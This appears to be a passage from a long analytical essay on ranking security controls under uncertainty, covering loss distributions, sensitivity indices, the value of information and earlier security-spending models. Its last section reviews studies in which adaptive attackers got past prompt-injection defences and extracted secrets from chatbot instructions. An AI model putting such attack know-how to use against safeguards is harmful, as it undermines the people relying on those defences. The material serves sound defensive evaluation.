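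Doubt about what the test measured weakens the ranking much more. If hiding the records does nothing to stop injections, access control removes $176,420 of expected loss and redaction removes $179,187. With costs uncertain by a factor of two, access control then ranks first on return 49% of the time, compared with 80% if the injection result is real. An analyst who thinks the result has an even chance of being an artefact should average the two and get about 64%. That doubt lowers access control's probability of ranking first by more than widening both cost ranges from a factor of two to a factor of three does.

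### Three numbers and several distributions

Moulton and colleagues describe the loss from leaked personal data with three numbers: $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. These do not determine an average. The analyst also has to choose a distribution, and the choice can more than double the result:

| Distribution for every loss range | Average loss per leak | Access control removes | Redaction removes | Ratio |
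|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Triangular | $185,000 | $294,400 | $179,200 | 1.64 |
| PERT | $117,500 | $184,900 | $113,700 | 1.63 |
| Lognormal, ends at 5th and 95th percentiles | $133,000 | $211,300 | $129,000 | 1.64 |
| Lognormal, ends at 10th and 90th percentiles | $251,000 | $426,500 | $243,700 | 1.75 |

When a range is lopsided, the triangular distribution puts most of the probability well above the most likely value, here $50,000. Ten of every eleven simulated leaks cost more than that, and half cost more than $166,000. An expert might well object to those figures. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) says interviewers usually ask for the most likely value first and then the extremes. It also considers asking for the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, but warns that people may give the same number for the median and the most likely value. If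 the $50,000 is really a median, the triangular distribution is the wrong shape.

The PERT distribution keeps the same minimum and maximum but puts more weight on the middle. From its parameters, as set out in *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models* (2024), the average works out as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

For leaked data that is $117,500, more than a third below the triangular average.

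A lognormal distribution has no maximum, so the analyst has to decide which percentiles the ends of the range represent. If $5,000 and $500,000 are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the median is $50,000 and the average is about $133,000. If they are the 10th and 90th, the median is still $50,000, but more probability lies beyond $500,000 and the average rises to about $251,000. Experts seldom know whether they have named a 5th percentile or a 10th, and here that changes the average by about $118,000 per leak. Also, $50,000 is no longer the most likely value, since the density of the first lognormal peaks at about $7,000.

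The extremes differ even more. One leak in a hundred costs over $453,000 under the triangular distribution, over $1.3 million under the first lognormal, and over $3.3 million under the second. Kovrr's *Same Inputs, Different Answers* (2026), from a company that sells cyber-risk models, treats the choice of distribution as a main reason why two analyses of the same risk disagree, and sensibly advises finding out which distribution each one used instead of averaging the results. But its claim that the choice changes the tail and not the median is wrong for this range, where the median is $166,000 under one distribution and $50,000 under another. Which distribution is closest to the truth depends on whether real losses have heavy tails, which we can't tell from the three numbers.

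The choice of distribution has little effect on the ranking when it is the same for every attack type. Across the table, the loss that access control removes varies from $184,900 to $426,500, but its ratio to the loss that redaction removes stays between 1.63 and 1.75, because changing every distribution affects both controls by similar proportions. Mixing distributions affects the ranking more. If the analyst uses the second lognormal for leaked data alone and keeps triangular distributions for the other four attack types, the ratio drops to 1.47. Access control's chance of ranking first on return, with costs uncertain by a factor of two, drops from 80% to 74%. For an analyst who only needs a ranking, treating all the attack types alike therefore matters more than finding the right distribution.

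### Sobol indices

Rank probabilities show how doubtful an order is without showing which inputs are responsible. The usual tool for dividing up uncertainty is the Sobol index, which measures how much of the output's variance comes from each input. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, write the two common versions, for an output Y and an input X, as

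first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

To compute the first index, the analyst fixes X at some value, averages the output over all the other inputs, repeats this for other values of X, and measures how much those averages vary. To compute the second, the total index, the analyst fixes every input except X and measures how much variance remains. The total index also includes the variance that X produces only in combination with other inputs, so the difference between the two indices measures interaction.

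In this example, the output is the return on access control, and the two uncertain inputs are the attempt rate and the cost. The attempt rate is either 0.05 or 1 a year for each type of attack, with equal odds. The cost has the same lognormal distribution as before, uncertain by a factor of two. The attempt rate alone accounts for 69.8% of the variance in the return, the cost alone for 16.6%, and their interaction for the remaining 13.6%. Each input's total index is its own share plus the interaction, which gives 83.4% for the attempt rate and 30.2% for the cost. These add up to more than 100% because the interaction is counted twice.

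On these figures, the attempt rate is the first input to study for predicting the return on access control. Studying it wouldn't help decide which control ranks first, because it cancels out when one return is divided by the other. If the output is the logarithm of that ratio, the attempt rate has an index of zero and the two costs have indices of 50% each.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger decision. Switzerland had three candidate sites for a nuclear waste repository, and one criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate of rock uplift had a large Sobol index at every site, because faster uplift makes exposure more likely at all three. But the same site had the lowest probability whatever the rate, so learning the rate would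 have greatly improved the estimates without changing the choice of site.

Sobol indices also depend on the distributions that the analyst assumes. If the two possible attempt rates were 0.5 and 1, with the formula for the return and the other inputs unchanged, the attempt rate's first-order share would fall from 69.8% to 34.0% and the cost's would rise from 16.6% to 59.4%. An index reflects both the model and the analyst's current uncertainty about its inputs, so it can't show that one input is inherently more important than another.

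Hart and Gremaud developed a way to check for this by calculating which small change to the input distributions would alter an index the most, then recalculating the index under that change by reweighting the existing simulation runs. The check adds almost no computation because it needs no further runs of the model. They adapted it from the method in their earlier paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), which also allows for dependent inputs and cites work in which changing the distributions reordered the indices. Ranges in AI security are often guesses, so an order of importance that holds up under this check deserves much more trust than an untested one.

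Another technique, Monte Carlo filtering, examines the ranking directly. The analyst sorts the draws into those where access control leads on return and those where redaction does, then compares the inputs in the two groups. Attempt rates would look the same in both groups, but costs would differ. Where redaction leads, the typical cost is about $45,000 for access control and $20,000 for redaction (geometric means, which suit lognormal variables). The company should therefore get price quotes to find out which control ranks first.

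### Inputs that move together

The calculations so far treat uncertain inputs as independent, which is often unrealistic. For example, the same engineers might install both controls, so both costs would rise if their time were more expensive than expected. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two costs raises access control's chance of ranking first on return from 80% to 88%, and a correlation of 0.8 raises it to 97%, because errors that change both costs by the same proportion don't affect their ratio. The chance falls to 75% at a correlation of −0.5, which could arise if whatever makes one control cheap tends to make the other expensive.

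Correlation can change the dollar figures as well as the order. Attackers may prefer companies with the most to lose, in which case frequent attacks and expensive leaks would go together. If the attempt rate and the loss per attack are each lognormal and uncertain by a factor of ten, a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms makes the expected loss 2.7 times what it would be if they were independent, even though neither range has changed. If the same correlation applies to every type of attack, the order of the controls stays the same, but the decision about whether to buy them could easily change.

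Analysts who combine estimates from several experts can accidentally lose the correlation between factors. An expert who expects many attacks may also expect most of them to succeed, and a simulation that takes one expert's attempt rate and another's success rate loses this correlation. The model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids this by taking all the factors in each draw from a single expert.

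Sobol indices are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. In *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use language models, one input had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48, although its correlation with another input was only −0.30. This would be impossible with independent inputs, because the total index includes the first-order index.

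Suppose, for example, that the logarithm of the expected loss is the sum of the logarithms of the attempt rate and the loss per attack, and that these two logarithms have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. Learning either input also gives information about the other, so each has a first-order index of 75%. Once one is known, the other has less left to contribute, so each has a total index of only 25%. The first-order indices add up to 150% and the total indices to 50%, so neither set divides the variance between the inputs.

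Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, study an alternative based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. To divide variance among inputs, the method adds the inputs in every possible order, measures how much more variance each one explains when it is added, and averages the results. The shares are never negative and always add up to 100%. In the small example each input gets 50%, as symmetry would suggest. In the earlier example with independent inputs, the attempt rate gets 76.6% of the variance in the return and the cost gets 23.4%, because the rule splits their interaction equally.

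That solves the accounting problem, but *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that Shapley effects have their own limitations. Like Sobol indices, they divide up the variance of an output, and for the return on access control, either method would lead the company to focus on the attempt rate.

### What better information is worth

Whether to investigate an input depends on what the company would do differently once it knew the answer. The expected value of perfect information puts this in dollars:

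value of perfect information = average of the best result in each case − best result on average

The first term is what a company can expect if it learns the truth before choosing, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses now. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) equates the difference with the most a decision maker would pay to learn the truth.

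Suppose again that the attempt rate is either 0.05 or 1 with equal odds, and that access control costs $30,000. Buying it gives a net benefit of $264,444 at the high rate and a net loss of $15,278 at the low rate. The average is a net benefit of $124,583, so a company that has to decide now should buy. If it could learn the rate first, it would buy only at the high rate, and its expected net benefit would be $132,222. Perfect information about the attempt rate is therefore worth $7,639.

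That sum is small, even though the purchase has a 50% chance of being a mistake, because the company risks wasting only $15,278 for an equal chance of gaining $264,444. No study that costs more than $7,639 could improve on simply buying the control.

Rank probabilities don't distinguish likely mistakes from expensive ones. Straub and colleagues give an invented example of choosing among three protective systems. Learning one parameter of the load on the system would change the choice 37% of the time and is worth €336,000. Learning the strength of the cheapest system would change the choice 36% of the time but is worth €459,000. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, a Swedish evaluation of a self-help app, warns that the evidence may remain quite uncertain even when one option is very likely to be the better one. It treats the value of perfect information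 as an upper limit on spending for further research.

The value of learning an uncertain input also depends on how close the decision is. Straub and colleagues examined a proposed flood basin on the Danube that would cost €41.8 million and was expected to prevent slightly more than that in damage. Knowing the exact size of indirect flood damage was worth €215,000. Lowering the discount rate from 2% to 1% gave future benefits more weight, which made the basin so clearly worthwhile that learning any of the inputs was worth practically nothing. The Sobol indices didn't change, because the inputs still had the same influence on the estimate.

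The same applies to the doubtful injection result. These figures assume that one attack of each type occurs every year, that the company will buy only one control, and that the result has an even chance of being an artefact. If both controls cost $30,000, finding out whether the result is an artefact is worth only about $1,400, because even if it is, access control would leave the company only slightly worse off than redaction. If access control costs $80,000, choosing it would be a $52,768 mistake if the result is an artefact, so finding out is worth about $26,000. Rerunning the test should cost much less than that, since Moulton and colleagues published their code.

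The value of perfect information is an upper limit, and real evidence may be worth much less, because part of the uncertainty is chance, which no study can remove. In the example of the three protective systems, knowing everything, including the future load, would be worth €2.3 million, but knowing everything that anyone could learn would be worth €0.92 million. Straub and colleagues recommend reporting the smaller figure.

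Even when the company can learn an uncertain input, doing so may take too long. Suppose it records attacks on an unprotected copy of the chatbot for a year before deciding, and that rounds of attacks arrive independently. A year without attacks has a 37% probability at the high rate and 95% at the low one, so observing one would lower the probability of the high rate from 50% to 28%. The expected rate would then be about 0.31, three times the break-even rate of 0.102, and the company should still buy. An attack during the year would only strengthen the case for buying, so the records would have no value for this decision.

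The company would need just over three years without an attempt before it changed its choice. Four companies with similar chatbots could gather enough evidence in one year by pooling their records, provided they face the same attempt rate. Those four years of combined records would be worth about $3,800 to each company making this decision, half the value of knowing the rate exactly.

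## Earlier models of computer-security spending

Between 2000 and 2019, researchers built many models of what to spend on protection against ordinary computer-security threats, such as stolen laptops, viruses and websites flooded with traffic. Few researchers tested whether uncertainty in the inputs would change their recommendations. In the one study below that tested this systematically, two controls stayed in every recommended set, but input errors of 10% to 15% changed the last one or two purchases.

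### A verdict that depended on reported losses

Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* (2000) added probability distributions to the annual loss expectancy of the 1970s. It used decision analysis, which splits a problem into the available choices, the uncertainties that make choosing hard, and the value of each outcome. The analyst starts with a simple model and adds detail only where it could matter.

Soo Hoo applied this approach to publicly reported, mostly anecdotal data on computer crime, and compared how much each input affected the results. He found that only the cheapest additional safeguards were worth buying, and that this would change only if the assumed costs and consequences of breaches were "radically erroneous".

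Soo Hoo nevertheless called this conclusion very weak, because many security experts thought the reported data understated computer crime. If the reports understated every kind of loss by the same proportion, the safeguards would rank the same by return, as the chatbot's controls did, but many that looked wasteful would pay for themselves.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known theoretical model of security spending dates from 2002, when Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds with no extra spending, and *L* the yearly loss the company would expect if every attack succeeded. The expected loss without extra spending is then *vL*. After the company spends *z*, the probability of success falls to S(*z*, *v*), so

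net benefit = (*v* − S(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar lowers the breach probability, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should keep spending until the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss. This is the first-order condition:

−(∂S/∂*z*) × *L* = 1

They worked through two families of breach-probability function, in which α and β set how productive the spending is (α > 0, β ≥ 1):

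- class I: S = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β
- class II: S = *v*^(α*z* + 1)

For both families, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. In class I with β = 1 it never exceeds 25%.

In class II, a fixed amount of money always halves whatever breach probability remains. For an expected loss of $100,000, the first-order condition gives these budgets:

| Spending that halves the breach probability | Best budget | Expected loss that remains |
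|---:|---:|---:|
| $10,000 | $27,900 | $14,400 |
| $20,000 | $35,900 | $28,900 |
| $50,000 | $23,600 | $72,100 |
| $70,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The optimal budget rises and then falls as protection gets more expensive, so a company with poor security tools may rightly spend less than one with good tools. Moderate errors in estimating how much protection costs add little to the total cost here. If an analyst thinks $10,000 halves the probability of a breach when it really takes $20,000, the company spends $27,900 instead of the optimal $35,900. This raises the total of spending and remaining expected losses by only about $1,200.

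The 37% bound holds for any function in which an extra dollar never removes a larger *percentage* of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The proof is short:

1. Let *g* be the share of the original breach probability that remains after spending *z*, and *r* the proportional rate at which the last dollar reduces it.
2. Earlier dollars worked at least as well as the last one, so *g* is at most e^(−*rz*). Rearranging gives *rz* ≤ −ln *g*.
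3. At the best budget, the last dollar removes one dollar of loss, so *r* × *g* × *vL* = 1.
4. Combining the two gives *z*/(*vL*) ≤ −*g* ln *g*, and the right-hand side is never larger than 1/e.

With other plausible functions, the best budget can exceed the bound. One example is S = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)², where spending *b* removes the risk completely. Each dollar still removes less risk than the one before, as Gordon and Loeb required, but it removes a growing percentage of what is left. If *b* and the expected loss are both $100,000, the best budget is $50,000, or 50% of the loss. An all-or-nothing control can justify even more. If $90,000 buys complete protection from a $100,000 expected loss and nothing cheaper works, the company should pay it. The 37% figure is therefore a poor spending cap for a company that doesn't know how its risk falls as spending rises.

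The model can size a budget but can't rank controls, because *z* is a sum of money. To draw the curve, someone must already know what the first $10,000 would buy, what the next $10,000 would buy, and how well each purchase would work. This knowledge amounts to a ranking of controls, which Gordon and Loeb took as given.

### Stable favourites and changeable last purchases

In *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017), Fielder, König and colleagues modelled a company's choice between security controls. They took ten controls and 13 software vulnerabilities from an earlier case study, whose figures were based on expert judgement. The company could leave each control out or install it at one of five levels, from the simplest to the most restrictive. For each control, they first solved a game between the company and an attacker, then searched for the combination of controls that minimised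 expected damage within a budget.

They replaced fixed values for each control's effectiveness with bell curves, made costs uncertain too, and raised the uncertainty in steps from zero to 25%. The controls they recommended, by number, were:

| Budget | No uncertainty | 15% uncertainty | 25% uncertainty |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 9 | 1, 3, 7 | 1, 3, 10 |
| 15 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 10 |
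| 20 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 9 |
| 25 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9 |

The selection includes controls 1 and 3 at every budget and level of uncertainty, and control 2 at budgets of 15 or more. The other controls change with the budget and the uncertainty. At a budget of 15, for example, 10% uncertainty is enough to replace control 4 with control 9.

These changes made little difference to expected damage. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average stayed between 26 and 29 at a budget of 10, and between 13.2 and 14.2 at a budget of 25. Fielder and colleagues conclude that uncertainty changes the recommended strategy but hardly affects the final expected loss. They explain that several controls do similar jobs, so small errors can change which one looks best.

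That result is reassuring about small, unrelated errors, but much less so about the kind that could change the chatbot ranking, where access control's entire effect on injections might be an artefact of the test. An uncertainty of 25% doesn't cover a control that fails to work at all. Fielder and colleagues also note that a better result from one control tends to offset a shortfall in another. This would not happen if an error affected several controls at once, for example because attackers had learned a technique that gets past all of them.

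Their results also show why a single ranked list can mislead. With no uncertainty, the best plan for a budget of 5 installs control 1 at level 4. If the budget doubles, the best plan installs control 1 only at level 3, because the money does more good when spent on control 9. A company that works down a ranked list as funds arrive would miss that combination.

More recent theory includes methods for making robust choices when effectiveness is uncertain. *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2024) compares two such methods on models of an attacker's possible routes through a system. One of them, minmax regret, selects the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice. In the earlier case where access control for the chatbot costs $80,000 and redaction $30,000, wrongly choosing access control costs the company $52,768 and wrongly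 choosing redaction costs it $65,257, so minmax regret selects access control. The method requires no probabilities, which is useful when there are no good estimates, but it would still select access control if the injection result were 90% likely to be an artefact.

### A competitor who decides whether to attack

In Fielder and colleagues' game, the attacker gains whatever the company loses. Real attackers have their own costs and fears, which the company can only guess at. Adversarial risk analysis expresses those guesses as probabilities. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a simplified version of a real case, a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff and 90 computers.

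The company faces fires, computer viruses and a competitor who may flood its website with traffic until customers leave. It can buy an anti-fire system, a firewall, staff training and one of four plans that absorb hostile traffic. That makes 40 portfolios, each of which it can combine with one of three insurance policies or none. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Draw one possible competitor, with its own appetite for risk and its own beliefs about how well attacks work.
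2. Find the number of attacks, from 0 to 30, that this competitor would prefer against a given traffic plan.
3. Repeat for 1,000 competitors, and use the share choosing each number as its probability.
4. Simulate the company's year 1,000 times for each combination of controls and insurance, and pick the one with the highest expected utility, a score that runs from 0 for a €7 million loss to 1 for no cost.

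The competitor's response varies widely between plans. The averages and success rates here follow from the study's published distributions:

| Traffic plan (gigabits per second) | Cost | Attacks that get through | Average number of attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | €0 | 100% | 28 |
| 2 | €2,400 | 95% | 28 |
| 5 | €3,600 | 44% | 27 |
| 10 | €4,800 | 3% | 21 |
| 1,000 | €12,000 | almost none | 0 |

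The best combination was the largest traffic plan, a firewall, the anti-fire system and comprehensive insurance, with an expected utility of 0.9954. The same combination with traditional insurance scored 0.9950, and with comprehensive insurance but no anti-fire system it scored 0.9949. The worst combinations scored about 0.82.

Rios Insua and colleagues note that the top alternatives differ little and that many inputs are pure judgement. They therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, but did not run one. Their published inputs are enough to do part of it.

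The order of the top two combinations is simulation noise. The comprehensive policy adds cover for removing viruses, worth about €130 a year once the firewall is in place, but its premium is €100 to €200 higher. The true difference is therefore under €100, while the reported gap in utility corresponds to about €1,800. Because fires are rare and expensive, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance with 1,000 simulated years per combination. The anti-fire system's place is better supported, since the system improves the company's expected position by about €5,000 a year.

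Insurance is chosen because its premium is unrealistically low. The insurer charges a few hundred euros to take on expected fire claims of about €19,000 a year. At a realistic premium, the company might well not buy it.

The choice of traffic plan depends on the competitor's attitude to risk. An attack on the 10-gigabit plan gains the competitor about €1,200 on average, because 97% of attacks fail. The attack costs about €5,700 on average, counting €792 for hired machines and a 0.2% chance of a €2.43 million penalty for being caught. A competitor interested only in average profit would not attack, so the company could save €7,200 by choosing this plan over the largest one. But Rios Insua and colleagues assumed a competitor who enjoys risk and attacks anyway. They give no data for this assumption, and changing it would change the recommended control.

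An error in the overall attempt rate did not affect the chatbot ranking, because both controls faced the same number of attacks. When attackers respond to what they see, each control has its own attempt rate, and an error about the attackers' motives can reverse the ranking.

### Six years of incidents at one organisation

The models above base their loss estimates largely on judgement. Kuypers and Maillart (2016), in *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience*, instead used records of 60,767 security incidents at a large US organisation between November 2008 and January 2015. They measured severity in hours of staff time. They observed what happened when the organisation introduced a control, but they did not rank controls or vary a model's inputs.

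The hours spent per incident have a heavy tail, with the 100 largest incidents taking 25% of all hours. In one six-month period, 14 of 3,355 incidents took 45% of the hours, and one of them took 2,762 hours, nearly a quarter of that period's total. Over the whole study period, the chance that an incident takes more than *x* hours falls roughly as 1/*x*^1.5 for large *x*.

With a tail this heavy, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so estimates of the average improve slowly as incidents are added. Halving the typical error takes about eight times as many incidents, compared with four times for data with finite variance. In some periods the most extreme incidents followed an even heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.8. If that pattern held for arbitrarily large incidents, the average would be infinite and controls could not be ranked by expected loss.

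The control was full-disk encryption, which makes the data on a lost laptop unreadable without a password. Before the encryption policy, a few lost devices holding sensitive information took up 45% of the time spent on lost devices. Afterwards, these cases disappeared, while the distribution of time spent on each of the other lost devices hardly changed. An analyst who looked only at the typical lost laptop would have concluded that encryption saved almost no time.

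Even here, the size of the benefit is unclear. Kuypers and Maillart also write that encryption cut the time spent on stolen devices by a factor of four, which is a reduction of 75%, not 45%. A control of the same price that saved 60% of the hours would rank above encryption if encryption saved 45%, but below it if encryption saved 75%. Some of the saving may also be legal rather than technical, because most US state laws don't require a company to notify people about a lost device if its data were fully encrypted.

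### Verendel's charge and a reply

Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed methods published between 1981 and 2008 and found the validity of most of them "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics, computer science and reliability theory, but had seldom checked the results against what happened in working systems. Better records would help with such checks.

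The best reply is *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, in which the security writer Adam Shostack objects to asking whether numbers can represent security "correctly". Doctors usefully measure many aspects of a person's health, he argues, even though numbers couldn't represent health correctly either. He would test a narrower claim, such as whether quantification can make the protection of confidential information "less bad".

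That is a fairer standard for a ranking, which only has to lead to better choices than a company would otherwise make. But neither Fielder and colleagues nor Rios Insua and colleagues tried to show that their rankings meet it. Both scored their recommendations with the same models that produced them. One commenter on Shostack's post, who had attended the workshop where Verendel presented the paper, predicted that anyone repeating the survey in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion. Another named Gordon–Loeb as a favourite example of work disconnected from empirical reality.

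The first commenter also suggested asking which experiment would prove each claim wrong. Such an experiment is hard to think of for the claim that security can be quantified. A claim that encryption saves more staff time than some other control is much easier to test. The organisation that Kuypers and Maillart studied had 15 sites with more than 250 recorded incidents each. It could have introduced encryption at some of those sites and the other control at the rest, then compared the staff hours.

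## Prompt-injection defences tested against attackers who adapt

Fielder and colleagues varied the effectiveness of office security controls by at most 25%. Published results for a single prompt-injection defence differ by far more, mainly because some testers run a fixed list of attacks while others keep changing the attack until it works. A control's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard the attacker tries, and an analyst's assumption about the attacker's effort can reverse a ranking.

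### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A static test runs the same prepared attacks against every defence, whereas in an adaptive test the attacker sees how the defence responds, revises the attack and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive tests of 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

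No type of defence reliably stopped adaptive attacks. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to stop the model from following instructions in it, let through as few as 1% of static attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained by its developers to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate detector, did somewhat better, with 71% of adaptive attacks succeeding. The rate was 76% for MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request to check whether it still takes the same actions, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

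These percentages can't be used directly in an expected-loss model. An attack in this study is a whole search, which can take many attempts, so multiplying 95% by the number of malicious emails a company receives would greatly overstate its losses. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that took. They warn against using the results to compare defences, since the tests differed between defences.

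### A ranking that reverses twice

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) did compare ten defences on equal terms. It tested them on AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email and payments. Its adaptive attacker is much weaker. The attacker learns only how often each version of an attack succeeded, and it gets six rounds of revision.

Two of the ten, PIGuard and ProtectAI, are small classifiers that delete suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. The first two rows below are results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, and the third comes from Nasr and colleagues:

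| Attack | Success against PIGuard | Success against ProtectAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive, six rounds, sees only successes | 28.0% | 15.4% |
| Adaptive, large search, sees the detector's scores | 71% | over 90% |

PIGuard ranks first against the fixed attack, second against the modest adaptive attacker, and first again against the strongest one. Only the first two rankings are directly comparable, because the last row comes from a separate study with a different set-up.

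With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded about 59% of the time and the six-round attack 52%. A product's effectiveness, the proportion by which it reduces these rates, depends on the attacker. PIGuard's falls from 100% against the fixed attack to 47% against the six-round attack, and ProtectAI's falls from 88% to 71%.

If a company expects both fixed and adaptive attacks, and every successful attack costs the same, PIGuard is the better choice as long as fewer than 36% of attempts are adaptive. If a successful adaptive attack costs ten times as much as a fixed one, perhaps because skilled attackers choose more valuable targets, that threshold falls to about 5%. Neither test provides evidence about the actual share of adaptive attempts.

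### Rules enforced outside the model

Some newer defences limit what an agent can do after reading an injection, rather than trying to recognise the injection. Progent, for example, checks each action the agent requests against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules for the task, and ordinary code enforces them.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on simulated banking, messaging and office tasks, using a small open model as the agent. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. With Progent, a standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%.

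An attacker who adapts can always go back to the standard attack, so the lower success rate in the second figure means only that the testers' adaptive attack wasn't the best one available. Taking whichever attack did better on each kind of task gives an average success rate of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues used one hand-written attack on one weak model, and they suspect that the wording meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. The low rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Ma and colleagues put more effort into attacking Progent and reached 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini, still well below the rates for the two classifiers.

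Progent also hinders legitimate work. In Narisetty and colleagues' tests, the agent's task completion rate under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Ma and colleagues found that the completion rate fell by at most seven percentage points on one set of tasks. On a more open-ended set, agents using two different models completed 46.7% and 36.7% of tasks without Progent, but fewer than 7% with it.

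A company can weigh this lost work against the loss removed. If Progent prevents 84% of injection losses and 40% of the agent's useful work, it does more harm than good whenever the work is worth more than about 2.1 times the expected loss from injections, even before counting the cost of extra model calls. With a seven-point drop from a high completion rate, the break-even ratio would be several times larger, so lost work deserves as much testing as the attack success rate.

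### Output filtering: worthless in one study, perfect in another

The output filter in the chatbot study blocked none of the 50 attempts to extract private data. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations on another chatbot, and only those with an output filter never leaked.

They put three secret strings in the chatbot's instructions and had a second AI system try to extract them, with ten attacks a round for up to 500 rounds. The other defences they tested individually all failed eventually:

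| Defence | Round of the first near-complete leak |
|---|---:|
| Screening incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |

A 25-round test would have missed all of these failures. Deep and colleagues ran one, and the worst leaks at that stage were partial. They report no leaks through the output filter in 15,000 further attacks, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe total 30,000.

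The two filters had quite different tasks. Deep and colleagues gave theirs the exact text to protect, and ordinary code blocked any reply containing a piece of it. Moulton and colleagues relied on a general policy file. Moulton's *Quantifying Return on Controls in LLM Cybersecurity* (2025), the thesis behind their study, describes the filter as ineffective "out of the box".

The perfect score is also partly due to how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. Their scoring program looked for exact matches with the protected text, and the filter blocked those same matches. Both would miss a reworded or encoded secret, so the test could hardly have found a leak that the filter missed. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and they recommend the company's product in the study.

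The definition of a leak matters for the other defences too. When Deep and colleagues combined every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, with a highest severity score of 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so none of the leaks contained a complete secret. If only the secrets are worth money, adding the filter to that combination prevented no measured loss.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect the documents that a chatbot retrieves, includes a test of both kinds of leak with and without an output guard. The guard cut word-for-word copying from 50% of trials to zero, but the attacker still recovered 31.7% of the hidden facts, compared with 40.8% without it. The guard was therefore 100% effective at preventing copying but about 22% effective at keeping facts secret, and the 22% could be due to chance because there were only 40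 trials.

These differences are large enough to change the chatbot ranking. As configured, the chatbot's output filter had a return on control of zero. If it had stopped all 50 leaks and left the other attacks unchanged, it would have removed about $177,800 of expected loss, and its return would have been 5.93, almost level with redaction at 5.97. If it had stopped only 22% of leaks, its return would have been about 1.3.

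A product ranking would list all three as "output filter", so a company can't use it to decide what to buy. The company first has to decide whether it stands to lose money from the release of an exact copy of a record or from anyone learning its contents, and then compare particular configurations.

### From one attempt to a campaign

An attack that rarely works is still dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

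1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The campaign therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same formula shows how a control loses its value against persistent attackers. Suppose a control reduces the success rate per attempt from 2% to 0.2%, so that it is 90% effective against a single attempt:

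| Attempts in the campaign | Success without the control | Success with the control | Reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 85% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 63% | 37% |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 98% | 2% |

If every success causes a new loss, such as another fraudulent payment, the analyst should count attempts and use the 90%. If the first success gives the attacker everything worth stealing, the analyst should count campaigns instead.

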